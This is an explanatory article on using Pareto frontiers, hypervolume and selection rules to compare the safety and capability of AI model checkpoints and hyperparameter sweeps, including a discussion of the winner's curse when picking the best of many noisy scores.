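# Pareto frontiers for safety and capability: choosing, comparing and reporting checkpoints and hyperparameters

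## What a safety-capability frontier shows

Researchers use a safety-capability frontier to compare methods for making AI models safer. Each method usually produces many models, and researchers score each model for safety (for example, the share of harmful requests it refuses) and capability (for example, the share of mathematics problems it solves). They plot every model as a point and keep only the points that no other point beats on both measures. These points form the frontier, usually called the Pareto frontier or Pareto front, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

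Researchers need both scores because either one alone is easy to raise. A language model that refuses everything scores very well on a refusal test but is useless. The same reasoning and kind of plot apply to other pairs of goals, such as learning a new task and remembering old ones, and several of the studies below include plots of such pairs.

### Why one method gives many models

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Researchers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Before training starts, they also choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a change each step makes. Many methods also have a strength setting, a hyperparameter that moves the method along the trade-off between safety and capability. The weight of a safety penalty is a typical example, since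 a heavier penalty tends to give a safer and less capable model. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in seed show how much chance affects the results.

A configuration is one method with one choice of hyperparameters, checkpoint and seed, and it appears as one point on the plot. A method's sweep is all the configurations researchers try for it. Sweeps grow quickly. Four learning rates, four penalty weights, three seeds and ten checkpoints per run give 480 points.

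Checkpoints from a single run can differ considerably in both safety and capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) four small open models on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-on matrices. With four LoRA settings and five epochs (passes through the data), each pairing of model and dataset gave 20 checkpoints. Accuracy on the new task rose through training for nearly every model and task. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two epochs, then less common. Two researchers who stopped the same run at the second and the fifth epoch would therefore reach different conclusions about its safety.

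Stopping at the wrong time does more damage in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied gradient ascent, a common technique that in effect runs ordinary training backwards on the data to forget. On the smallest task of a benchmark built from 200 invented authors, the model trained with gradient ascent forgot best at the sixth step, and its scores fell drastically after that.

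### Dominance and the observed frontier

With two scores per configuration there is usually no single best one, so researchers fall back on a weaker comparison. Configuration X dominates configuration Y if X is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Write m₁ for capability and m₂ for safety, with higher values better on both. Then X dominates Y if and only if

mₖ(X) ≥ mₖ(Y) for every k, and mₗ(X) > mₗ(Y) for at least one l.

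*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definition for costs, where lower is better, so the inequalities are reversed. Neither of two configurations dominates the other if their scores are identical or if each is better on a different measure.

The observed frontier is the set of configurations in a sweep whose measured scores no other configuration dominates. Take six configurations, four from a method A and two from a method B:

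| Configuration | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 70 | 80 |
| A2 | 66 | 89 |
| A3 | 60 | 93 |
| A4 | 64 | 85 |
| B1 | 68 | 86 |
| B2 | 61 | 90 |

A2 dominates A4, with 66 against 64 on capability and 89 against 85 on safety. B1 also dominates A4. In descending order of capability, the other five are A1, B1, A2, B2 and A3, with safety scores of 80, 86, 89, 90 and 93. Safety rises each time capability falls, so none of the five dominates another, and all of them are on the observed frontier of the two methods combined.

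Dominated points are common in real sweeps, even when only a strength setting varies. Zhang and colleagues added a term to their unlearning method that rewards the model for keeping its other knowledge, and varied the term's weight from 0 to 5. General usefulness rose across the whole range. Forgetting quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, and fell only when they raised it further, for instance from 2 to 5. A weight of 2 therefore dominates a weight of 0, and the trade-off begins around 2.

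The true frontier is the one researchers would see if they knew every configuration's scores without error. The observed frontier differs from it because measurements are noisy and because a sweep covers only a few of the settings that a method allows. Feurer and colleagues call the result of any search an approximation because nothing guarantees that the search has found the best solutions, or all of them.

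### The convex hull

Some analysts trim the frontier further, to its convex hull. They join frontier points with straight lines to form an outer boundary and drop the points that fall inside it. According to *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), an option belongs to the hull if no weighted average of other options dominates it.

B2 fails that test. Averaging A2 and A3 with weights of one sixth and five sixths gives a capability of 61 and a safety of about 92.3, while B2 has the same capability and a safety of only 90. B2 is on the frontier because no actual configuration dominates it, but it is inside the hull because this average does. The other four frontier points are on the hull.

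*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives an equivalent description of the hull that is easier to apply to decisions. The hull contains the options that maximise a weighted sum of the objectives for some choice of weights. B2 has one more point of safety than A2 and five fewer of capability, so it scores higher only if a point of safety is worth more than five points of capability. B2 has one more point of capability than A3 and three fewer of safety, so it scores higher only if a point of safety is worth less than a third of a point of capability. No weights satisfy both conditions, so anyone who ranks models by a weighted sum will never choose B2.

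This counts against B2 only if a developer can achieve the averaged scores. A developer who can run both A2 and A3 could achieve them over many requests by sending each request to one of the two at random, with odds of one to five. A developer who has to ship a single model cannot do this, so B2 remains a real option between A2 and A3. Whether the averaged scores are achievable also determines how to join the points on a plot, which a later section covers.

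### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the usual way to reduce a frontier to one number. It is the area (or, with three or more measures, the volume) that the frontier dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) describes this region as the space covered by boxes that each have the reference point as lower corner and a frontier point as upper corner, so overlaps count only once.

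Let the reference point be a capability of 50 and a safety of 70. The area for method A splits into vertical strips, each as tall as the best safety score still available at that capability or above:

- from 50 to 60, A3 sets the height at 23, which gives 230
- from 60 to 66, A2 sets it at 19, which gives 114
- from 66 to 70, A1 sets it at 10, which gives 40

The total is 384. For method B, B2 covers 11 × 20 = 220 and B1 adds 7 × 16 = 112, for a total of 332. The five frontier points of both methods together cover 230 + 20 + 95 + 32 + 20 = 397.

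Method A's hypervolume is 52 larger than method B's, but adding B's points to A's raises the total by 13. B1, which fills a gap between A1 and A2, accounts for 12 of that increase. A4 adds nothing because it is dominated.

If one frontier's points dominate every point of another, the first frontier always has the higher hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls this property strict Pareto compliance. But a higher hypervolume does not imply dominance, as Feurer and colleagues also point out. Here A has a higher hypervolume than B, but no configuration of A dominates B1 or B2.

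Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, so a value reported without one is close to meaningless. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolume can be highly sensitive to this choice. It follows a common convention of placing the point, on each measure, a tenth of the frontier's range below the frontier's worst value. For the six configurations, that gives a reference point of (59, 78.7) and hypervolumes of 81.3 for A and 73.7 for B, which shrinks A's lead from about 16% to about 10%. Someone who considers a capability of 64 or less worthless might instead use (64, 78). A3 and B2 then fall outside the box and add nothing, and B leads with 32 to A's 30.

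### Why a frontier and not one point per method

The simplest way to compare two methods is to take one model from each, but any difference between the models then mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the setting. Method B looks better on both measures when B1 is compared with A4, but more capable and less safe when B1 is compared with A2, even though only method A's setting has changed.

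Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how large this effect can be with SafeLoRA, a safety method that takes a finished LoRA update and, where the update strays too far, projects it back onto directions in the weights associated with safe behaviour. For SafeLoRA they reported two checkpoints, the most accurate and the safest. For plain LoRA they reported the most accurate. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8k) and science questions (Science10k), where harm is the percentage of answers to unsafe prompts that an automatic judge flagged as harmful:

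| Method and checkpoint | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k harm | Science10k accuracy | Science10k harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46 | 6.93 | 74.07 | 3.62 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 | 69.93 | 6.72 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73 | 2.50 | 67.73 | 3.29 |

On GSM8k, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gives up almost 19 points of accuracy to reduce harm by about 4.4 points, while the most accurate one gives up only 0.7 points of accuracy and still reduces harm by 3.75 points. On Science10k, plain LoRA dominates the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, which is both less accurate and more harmful, but it does not dominate the safest one. Reporting only one SafeLoRA checkpoint would therefore mislead readers about the method. Even with both, the table may make SafeLoRA look better than a full frontier would, because it omits any safer checkpoints plain LoRA had.

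A frontier removes much of this ambiguity. It shows the range of trade-offs each sweep achieved, and it allows matched comparisons, which hold one measure at a fixed level and compare methods on the other.

An influential early example for language models concerned reward and drift, not safety and capability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, a way of training a model directly on pairs of answers in which one answer is the preferred one. The standard approach at the time first trained a separate reward model and then applied a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. Both approaches pursue the same objective:

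maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β is the strength setting, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. For each β, the ideal model is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. A small β therefore favours reward, while a large β keeps the model close to the reference. Since the objective is a weighted sum of two measures, each β gives a point on the convex hull of the ideal trade-off between reward and drift. Actual training falls short of that ideal, and the frontier can show by how much.

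Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs across the methods. They used four values of β for DPO and four target divergences for PPO. Plain supervised training on the preferred answers had no such setting, so they varied the seed instead. Every 100 steps, they measured each model's average reward and divergence on test prompts, so each run contributed many points. They plotted both measures because a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence is not necessarily an improvement. DPO's frontier lay above PPO's, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

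Rafailov and colleagues could draw this frontier only because the task, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, had a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier. Summarisation and dialogue have no such reward, so for those tasks they compared win rates against reference answers. On summaries, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero (no randomness in the choice of words), which was PPO's best setting. They add that they had not meaningfully tuned β for this task and that the figures may understate what DPO can do, which is a weakness of comparing methods at single points.

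Some hyperparameters may mainly change how fast a model moves along a trade-off curve, not the curve itself. In an appendix to the unlearning paper, Zhang and colleagues remark that changing the learning rate may alter how many steps a method needs to reach its best forgetting, but is "less likely to alter the Pareto curves". If this held generally, a researcher could save checkpoints along one run and skip the sweep over learning rates. However, the remark covers only a small synthetic experiment, with 128 trainable parameters and 1,200 data points. Its curves are training paths averaged over five instances, not frontiers picked from a wide sweep. In the same experiment, the strength setting β did change the path of the new method, which turned into that of gradient ascent as β approached zero.

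A frontier can also be used to assess the base model that fine-tuning starts from. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which ways of pretraining a model make it easiest to fine-tune without losing its earlier abilities. They argue that "a single fine-tuned checkpoint does not provide a complete picture" because the result depends so much on the fine-tuning settings. They therefore fine-tuned each base model many times, with learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth, and summarised it by the frontier between its loss on the new data and its loss on the original pretraining data (loss measures error, so lower is better). The study took more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

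The frontiers showed an advantage of the optimizer SAM that the base models' losses did not. SAM looks for weights that tolerate small changes. Base models pretrained with it had losses similar to or slightly worse than those of models pretrained with AdamW, the standard optimizer. But after fine-tuning on computer code to the same loss on the new data, the SAM model's pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 and the AdamW model's by 0.5.

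### Three claims that readers take from a plot

A frontier plot can support claims of quite different strength, and papers do not always separate them.

The most modest claim a safety-capability frontier supports is that researchers trained these models and obtained these scores. For example, A2 scored 66 and 89 on the chosen tests. This claim requires only honest records.

Saying that the method can reach these points is a further claim, because it predicts what would happen if someone else applied the method. It assumes that the scores were not lucky, but the best of many noisy measurements often are. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make such a claim in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers. For each method, they drew a frontier between performance on a new task and performance on old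 ones, and they describe this curve as the best trade-off the method can achieve. Reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the old performance, while supervised fine-tuning lost much of it.

A sweep is evidence that a method can do at least this well, but not that it can do no better. In a later experiment in the same paper, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. With arbitrary correct labels, supervised fine-tuning forgot more than reinforcement learning did. They then worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and with those labels supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning. The earlier curve therefore showed what supervised fine-tuning reached with one kind of data, not the limit of the method.

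Claiming that one method is better than another requires the most evidence. Both methods need a fair search over configurations, and the better one must lead in the part of the plot that matters to the user. In the six-point example, A has the larger hypervolume and includes both the most capable model and the safest one. But A had four configurations to B's two, and only B1 meets the needs of a user who requires a capability of at least 67 and a safety of at least 85.

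## Rules for choosing one configuration from a sweep

A developer usually ships one model, and most results tables give each method one row, so someone has to choose one configuration from each sweep. When several points are on the frontier, the choice depends on how much capability the developer would give up for more safety. Every selection rule implies how much to give up, even if the researchers who use it never say so.

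### The common rules

The table defines the common rules and applies them to the six configurations from the previous section. As before, m₁ is capability and m₂ is safety.

| Rule | Configuration to keep | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | the one saved at the end of training | depends on training order |
| Best on one measure | highest m₁, or highest m₂ | A1, or A3 |
| Plain sum | highest m₁ + m₂ | A2 |
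| Weighted sum, capability counted double | highest 2m₁ + m₂ | B1 |
| Product or geometric mean | highest m₁ × m₂ | A2 |
| Harmonic mean | highest 2m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) | B1 |
| Safest above a capability floor of 68 | highest m₂ among those with m₁ ≥ 68 | B1 |
| Most capable above a safety floor of 90 | highest m₁ among those with m₂ ≥ 90 | B2 |

The scores are the same in every row, yet method A wins under some rules and method B under others. The rule alone decides.

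Keeping the last checkpoint requires no scores, but it assumes that the planned length of training was right. This rule cannot choose between learning rates or penalty weights, so anyone who varied those needs a second rule. Taking the best configuration on one measure ignores the other measure, except perhaps to break ties.

A weighted sum sets a fixed exchange rate between the measures. If a developer would give up r points of safety for one more point of capability, the best configuration is the one with the highest r·m₁ + m₂. In the example, the choice depends on r as follows:

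- r above 3: A1
- r between 1.5 and 3: B1
- r between 2/3 and 1.5: A2
- r below 2/3: A3

Adding the safety and capability scores sets r, the weight on capability relative to safety, to 1. This is neutral only if a point means the same on both tests. Writing safety as a fraction and capability as a percentage multiplies r by 100.

Unlearning papers often write the plain sum as a difference. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, scores each checkpoint by its average performance on the material to keep minus its average performance on the material to forget. If safety is 100 minus the second average, this gives the same ranking as m₁ + m₂.

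When a rule multiplies the two scores, the exchange rate between them depends on their values. A 1% relative gain on one measure roughly offsets a 1% relative loss on the other, so a point of capability is worth about m₂/m₁ points of safety. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks configurations identically. For the harmonic mean the rate is (m₂/m₁)², which gives still more weight to whichever score is lower. Between A2 and B1, the rates are about 1.3 for the product and 1.7 for the harmonic mean. B1 is selected over A2 when the rate is above 1.5, so the product selects A2 and the harmonic mean selects B1, both by narrow margins.

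Rescaling a score does not change which configuration has the highest product, but moving its zero point can. Suppose the capability test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 on average. A researcher who subtracts 25 from every capability score gets a product of 3,698 for B1 and 3,649 for A2, and the choice switches to B1.

Means of this kind are common in unlearning. *GONE* (2026) scores four learning rates per method by the harmonic mean of how well the model forgot the target and how well it kept the surrounding knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, uses the harmonic mean of a memorisation score and a utility score. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) multiplies five measures, squaring three of them first, which gives those three twice the weight of the others in a geometric mean.

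A developer who takes the safest configuration above a capability floor treats anything below the floor as unacceptable and gives no credit for capability beyond it. A safety floor does the same with safety and capability swapped. Floors can select any point on the frontier, including B2, which no weighted sum can select. The choice can also be very sensitive to where the floor is set. As the capability floor in the example rises from 60 to 70, the choice moves from A3 to B2, A2, B1 and finally A1, and the winning method changes four times.

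The baseline used to set the floor also matters. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) considers only configurations that keep at least 95% of the original model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and selects the one with the lowest accuracy on questions about hazardous biology or computer security.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) sets the floor relative to the sweep instead. A configuration must achieve at least 90% of the strongest forgetting in the sweep, and the one that keeps the most utility among those that qualify is chosen. This avoids choosing a model that lost most of its utility for slightly more forgetting, but it lets a useless configuration affect the result. In the six-point example, 90% of the highest safety score is 83.7, and the most capable configuration above that is B1. If a seventh configuration with a safety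 of 99 and a capability of only 30 is added, the floor rises to 89.1. B1 and A2 then fall below the floor, and B2 is chosen.

### How recent papers choose

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, choose a configuration by a plain sum of three scores. Their method, BRT-Align, steers the model as it generates text, without changing its weights. A small network predicts from the model's internal state whether the text is heading towards something harmful. When the prediction falls below a threshold, the method samples small changes to that state and applies the one with the best predicted outcome. The threshold and the maximum size of the change are hyperparameters, and Karnik and Bansal tried 20 combinations on most models and 32 on the largest. They tried 48 for RE-Control, an earlier steering method.

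For each model, they kept the setting with the highest sum of safety rate, coherence and diversity on the BeaverTails test set. BeaverTails is a collection of prompts and responses covering 14 kinds of harm. The safety rate is the share of responses that a classifier labels inoffensive. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response, and diversity measures how little the response repeats itself. A later section explains why choosing a setting on test data inflates its scores.

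When these scores are weighted equally, the ones that vary most have the most influence on the sum. Across the four methods tested on Qwen2-1.5B, the safety rate ranges from 0.117 to 0.848, while coherence ranges only from 0.466 to 0.564 and diversity from 0.193 to 0.355. If the scores vary in similar proportions within a sweep, the setting with the highest sum will often be the safest one or close to it.

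Setting a minimum coherence could change which method wins. On Ministral-8B, the two variants of BRT-Align reached safety rates of 0.694 and 0.665 with coherence of 0.416 and 0.452, while RE-Control had a safety rate of 0.380 and coherence of 0.558. A developer who required coherence of at least 0.5 would reject both BRT-Align results and choose RE-Control. Other BRT-Align settings may well meet that minimum at a lower safety rate, but the table includes only the settings with the highest sum. Better settings may also lie outside the grids that were searched. On Llama2-7b, the sum selected the largest available change size for BRT-Align and the largest available step size and number of steps for RE-Control.

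Other papers describe the rule only in words. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first suppress a skill with an existing unlearning method and then train a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one, which makes the skill harder to relearn. For each unlearning method they tried eight learning rates and took the one with the best trade-off between what the model kept and what it forgot, without a formula. They do print every result. In their arithmetic experiment the model should keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. These are the chosen settings and their neighbours for two methods, MaxEnt, which trains the model towards uniform guessing on the unwanted material, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of it:

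| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy to keep (%) | Accuracy to lose (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.00007 | 83.0 | 5.25 | 77.75 |
| MaxEnt | 0.00008 | 80.75 | 1.75 | 79.0 |
| MaxEnt (chosen) | 0.00009 | 79.5 | 1.25 | 78.25 |
| RMU | 0.000007 | 68.0 | 13.75 | 54.25 |
| RMU (chosen) | 0.000008 | 61.5 | 6.75 | 54.75 |
| RMU | 0.000009 | 52.0 | 3.5 | 48.5 |

The difference rule selects the same RMU setting as Lee and colleagues but not the same MaxEnt setting, because a learning rate of 0.00008 scores higher than their choice. Both of their choices would follow if removing one point of unwanted accuracy were worth about 2.5 to 2.9 points of wanted accuracy, but the paper gives no such weight. The omission matters little here because the two MaxEnt settings are almost equally good. In a paper that reported only the chosen settings, however, it could hide a choice between settings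 that differed much more.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) calls for the configuration with the sharpest decline on the target knowledge and minimal loss on MMLU. This rule is even harder to apply. When there is a trade-off, the configuration with the sharpest decline is usually not the one with the smallest loss, and the description does not specify which to choose.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed guardrail, under which an unlearning method cannot win if its perplexity on the material the model should keep is above 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gives each correct token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1 in 10 on average, and lower is better. The paper also shows the results without the guardrail. Its own method, GraphSU, looks for training examples related to the ones a user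 wants deleted and weakens those too. The paper also measures leakage, the share of probing prompts to which the model still gives an answer close to the deleted one.

The guardrail matters most when the task is to delete complete answers from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. With GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, the method with the least leakage depends on the cap as follows:

| Maximum perplexity | Least leakage | Leakage | Perplexity |
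|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SELU | 92.88% | 1.29 |
| 10 | GraphSU | 46.83% | 3.27 |
| none | GRU | 38.13% | 79.11 |

GRU leaks less than GraphSU but badly damages the model, and SELU hardly damages the model but deletes almost nothing. Khan and colleagues' unfiltered frontier includes all three methods, along with DPO, which has a leakage of 99.88% and a perplexity of 1.24. GraphSU wins under any cap from 3.27 up to just below 79.11, so the exact value of 10 is not critical. The cap changes the winner in only one of the six comparisons on GPT-2 Medium, which cover two benchmarks and three kinds of deletion. GraphSU has the least leakage in the other five with or without the cap. All of these results come from a single training seed, so they do not show how much the numbers would vary between training runs.

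### When to stop training

If accuracy is the only criterion, the last checkpoint is hard to beat. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared selection rules on 60 completed fine-tuning runs in mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run and a little over 300 separate examples for choosing among them. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those examples improved accuracy on new problems by 0.01 points over the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing the one with the lowest loss reduced accuracy by 0.70 points (interval 0.09 to 1.37). On 12 further runs with common-sense questions, choosing by accuracy gave a gain of 0.09 points, while choosing by loss reduced accuracy by 0.96 points.

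In a larger set of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. Choosing a better checkpoint could therefore have improved results in principle, but the rules could not reliably identify the good ones.

Chang and colleagues did not measure safety, and the last checkpoint is a riskier choice when safety also matters. Zhang and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs collapsed soon after their best point, so their last checkpoints were ruined.

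Researchers who train on preferences can also use the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answers over the rejected ones. Training already produces this number because it is closely tied to what DPO optimises. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested whether a higher margin goes with a more capable model. He trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and lasted 200 steps. He scored the models on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. A positive score means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

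For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and the logic score across the 13 values was −0.91, so the runs that looked best by margin tended to be the worst at logic. For Mistral-7B the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.27, but choosing by margin would still have gone wrong:

| Mistral-7B run | Margin | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | False claims | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
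| β = 0.1 | 8.3 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | −0.09 | 2.02 |
| β = 0.008 | 7.3 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 1.29 | 3.61 |

The run with the highest margin is worse in all five categories than the run with the second-highest margin. Choosing by GSM8K accuracy would have selected a third value, 0.02, at which the logic score was −0.02.

Pollanen concludes that stopping early on the basis of the margin may select worse models. That goes a step beyond the evidence, because his sweep compares runs of equal length at different values of β, not checkpoints within a run. The logic score also rests on only three probes, and near some values of β its sign changed from one seed to another. The correlation for LLaMA-2 is strong enough to make the margin a poor sole criterion for that model, but the study does not show how often the problem occurs elsewhere. (He describes a larger β as stronger alignment pressure,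 the reverse of its effect in the DPO objective, but the comparison between margin and probe scores stands under either reading.)

Even a good criterion can lead to different choices of configuration at different lengths of training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small open models with six training objectives. They used the same data, learning rate and LoRA settings and varied the amount of training from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They measured safety by attack success rate, which is how often a model complies with harmful requests wrapped in one of five jailbreak prompts.

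Two of the objectives, inoculation prompting and ORPO, show the effect most clearly. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, which is meant to make the model associate such behaviour with being asked for it. ORPO adds a term to ordinary fine-tuning that rewards the model for favouring safe answers over unsafe ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K, all six objectives had similar attack success rates up to 50,000 tokens. ORPO had the lowest accuracy, so a researcher who stopped there would have rejected it. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, however, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate.

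At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with an attack success rate of 9.3%, and ORPO reached 60.0% with 8.7%. Choosing ORPO would give up 13.5 points of accuracy for an attack success rate only 0.6 points lower, and inoculation prompting scores much higher on the plain sum of accuracy and safety. However, on a third measure, models trained with inoculation prompting at the largest budgets agreed more often with statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, while models trained with ORPO showed no significant change.

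Averaging over all of training gives another ranking. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning as one of the most vulnerable objectives because its attack success rate rises fastest. But its average rate on GSM8K, across all budgets and attacks, is 8.5%, compared with 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 6.8% for ORPO. The intervals for ordinary fine-tuning and inoculation prompting overlap, so their order is uncertain, but the average does not support calling inoculation prompting safer. Each objective also had only one setting, so a different penalty weight might change the order at any budget.

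### Is a fixed rule arbitrary?

In the six-point example, a capability floor of 66 selects A2 and a floor of 68 selects B1, but nothing in the example determines which floor to use. A critic could say that a fixed rule merely presents a personal preference as a number. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) warns that the selection criterion can change the ranking of methods, and it plots every configuration instead of choosing one per method. *OpenUnlearning* also treats the choice of measures for selection as an open question.

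Plotting every configuration in a sweep is good practice, but a developer has to choose one to release, and a follow-up experiment usually has to start from one model. An arbitrary rule for choosing, such as a minimum score on one metric, can still be useful if researchers state it before they see the results. Readers can then apply the rule to the published scores and check that it selects the reported configuration, and the researchers cannot adjust the minimum afterwards to favor their own method.

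*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a detailed rule for choosing a checkpoint. A checkpoint qualifies if it succeeds at the unwanted tasks at most 10% of the time and its success on the other tasks has fallen by at most 10 percentage points. Among qualifying checkpoints, the researchers choose the one with the highest success on the other tasks, or the earlier one if there is a tie. If no checkpoint qualifies, they drop the second condition. If none meets the first condition either, they choose the checkpoint with the least success at the unwanted tasks. These fallbacks spare the researchers from having to improvise when a method performs badly.

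Stating a rule in an appendix does not show when the researchers adopted it, so some papers describe the order of events. *Where, What, and How to Forget* fixes the configuration before opening the final test data, and Chang and colleagues fixed the whole protocol for their common-sense runs before training began.

Neither precaution makes a rule sensible. Choosing by preference margin is checkable, but it would have selected the worse Mistral model. Researchers may also know from earlier experiments which rule suits their method and announce that one in advance. It is more informative to report how far the rule can change before the conclusion does, as Khan and colleagues do for their perplexity cap. The conclusion in the six-point example is much more sensitive to the rule. Method A wins if a point of capability is worth 1.4 points of safety and method B wins if it is worth 1.6, and few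 developers could say which value is closer to their own view.

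## Why the best of many noisy scores is overstated

Every selection rule favors high measured scores. A score can be high because the model is good or because the test happened to suit it. The winner of a sweep has usually had some luck, so its score tends to overstate its true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is also called the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which is about analysts who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate.

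### How choosing the maximum selects lucky errors

Let tᵢ be the true score of configuration i, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The measured score mᵢ also contains an error eᵢ:

mᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ

The errors average zero, so a researcher who picks one configuration before testing it gets an unbiased estimate, but picking the highest scorer after testing several gives an estimate that is too high on average. If all the true scores are equal, the configuration with the highest measured score is the one with the highest error, and the highest of several errors is above zero on average. If the true scores differ, the winner may have scored highest because it is better, because it was lucky, or both, so its expected error is smaller but still positive.

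Suppose K configurations have equal true scores and independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ (the typical size of an error). The winner's score is then too high by κσ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables:

| K | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Most of the overstatement comes from the first few configurations. Choosing the best of ten overstates the score by an expected 1.54 standard errors, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26. The common approximation √(2 ln K), where K is the number of configurations, gives 2.80 for K = 50, which is well above the correct value.

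### Fifty equally unsafe checkpoints

Suppose fifty checkpoints all respond unsafely to 10% of prompts. A researcher tests each one on 200 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate. The standard error of each rate is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or 2.12 percentage points. If the errors are independent and approximately normal, the lowest rate should be about 2.25 standard errors below 10%, near 10 − 2.25 × 2.12 ≈ 5.2%. An exact calculation, without the normal approximation, gives 5.5%, or about 11 unsafe responses in 200.

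A paper could then report that careful checkpoint selection had almost halved the rate of unsafe responses, when it had changed nothing. Readers could not detect this mistake from an ordinary error bar. For 11 unsafe responses in 200, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.1% to 9.6% and misses the true rate, because it assumes that the researcher picked the checkpoint before seeing any results.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is the true performance a decision-maker loses by not picking the best option. In this example, regret is zero because all the checkpoints are equally good, but the winner's estimate is off by almost 5 points.

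Even a single configuration can suffer from the winner's curse if researchers report it only when it beats a baseline. A change that truly makes a model worse by one standard error will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that, in those cases, the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53 standard errors on average.

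### When the checkpoints really differ

Real differences weaken the curse because luck then decides fewer contests. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values spaced evenly apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the results, which had made the curse fade too quickly. These are the corrected figures, in standard errors:

| Spacing of true values | Overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
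|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a larger sweep it is easier to describe the true scores by their standard deviation, s. If they are also normally distributed, the expected overstatement is

κσ² / √(s² + σ²).

Hu and Tang derive this formula for self-improving systems, and Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an equivalent one for model selection. Applied to fifty checkpoints with an average unsafe rate of 10% and a standard error of 2.12 points, it gives roughly these results:

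| Standard deviation of true rates | Lowest measured rate | True rate of that checkpoint | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.2% | 10.0% | 4.8 points |
| 1 point | 4.7% | 9.0% | 4.3 points |
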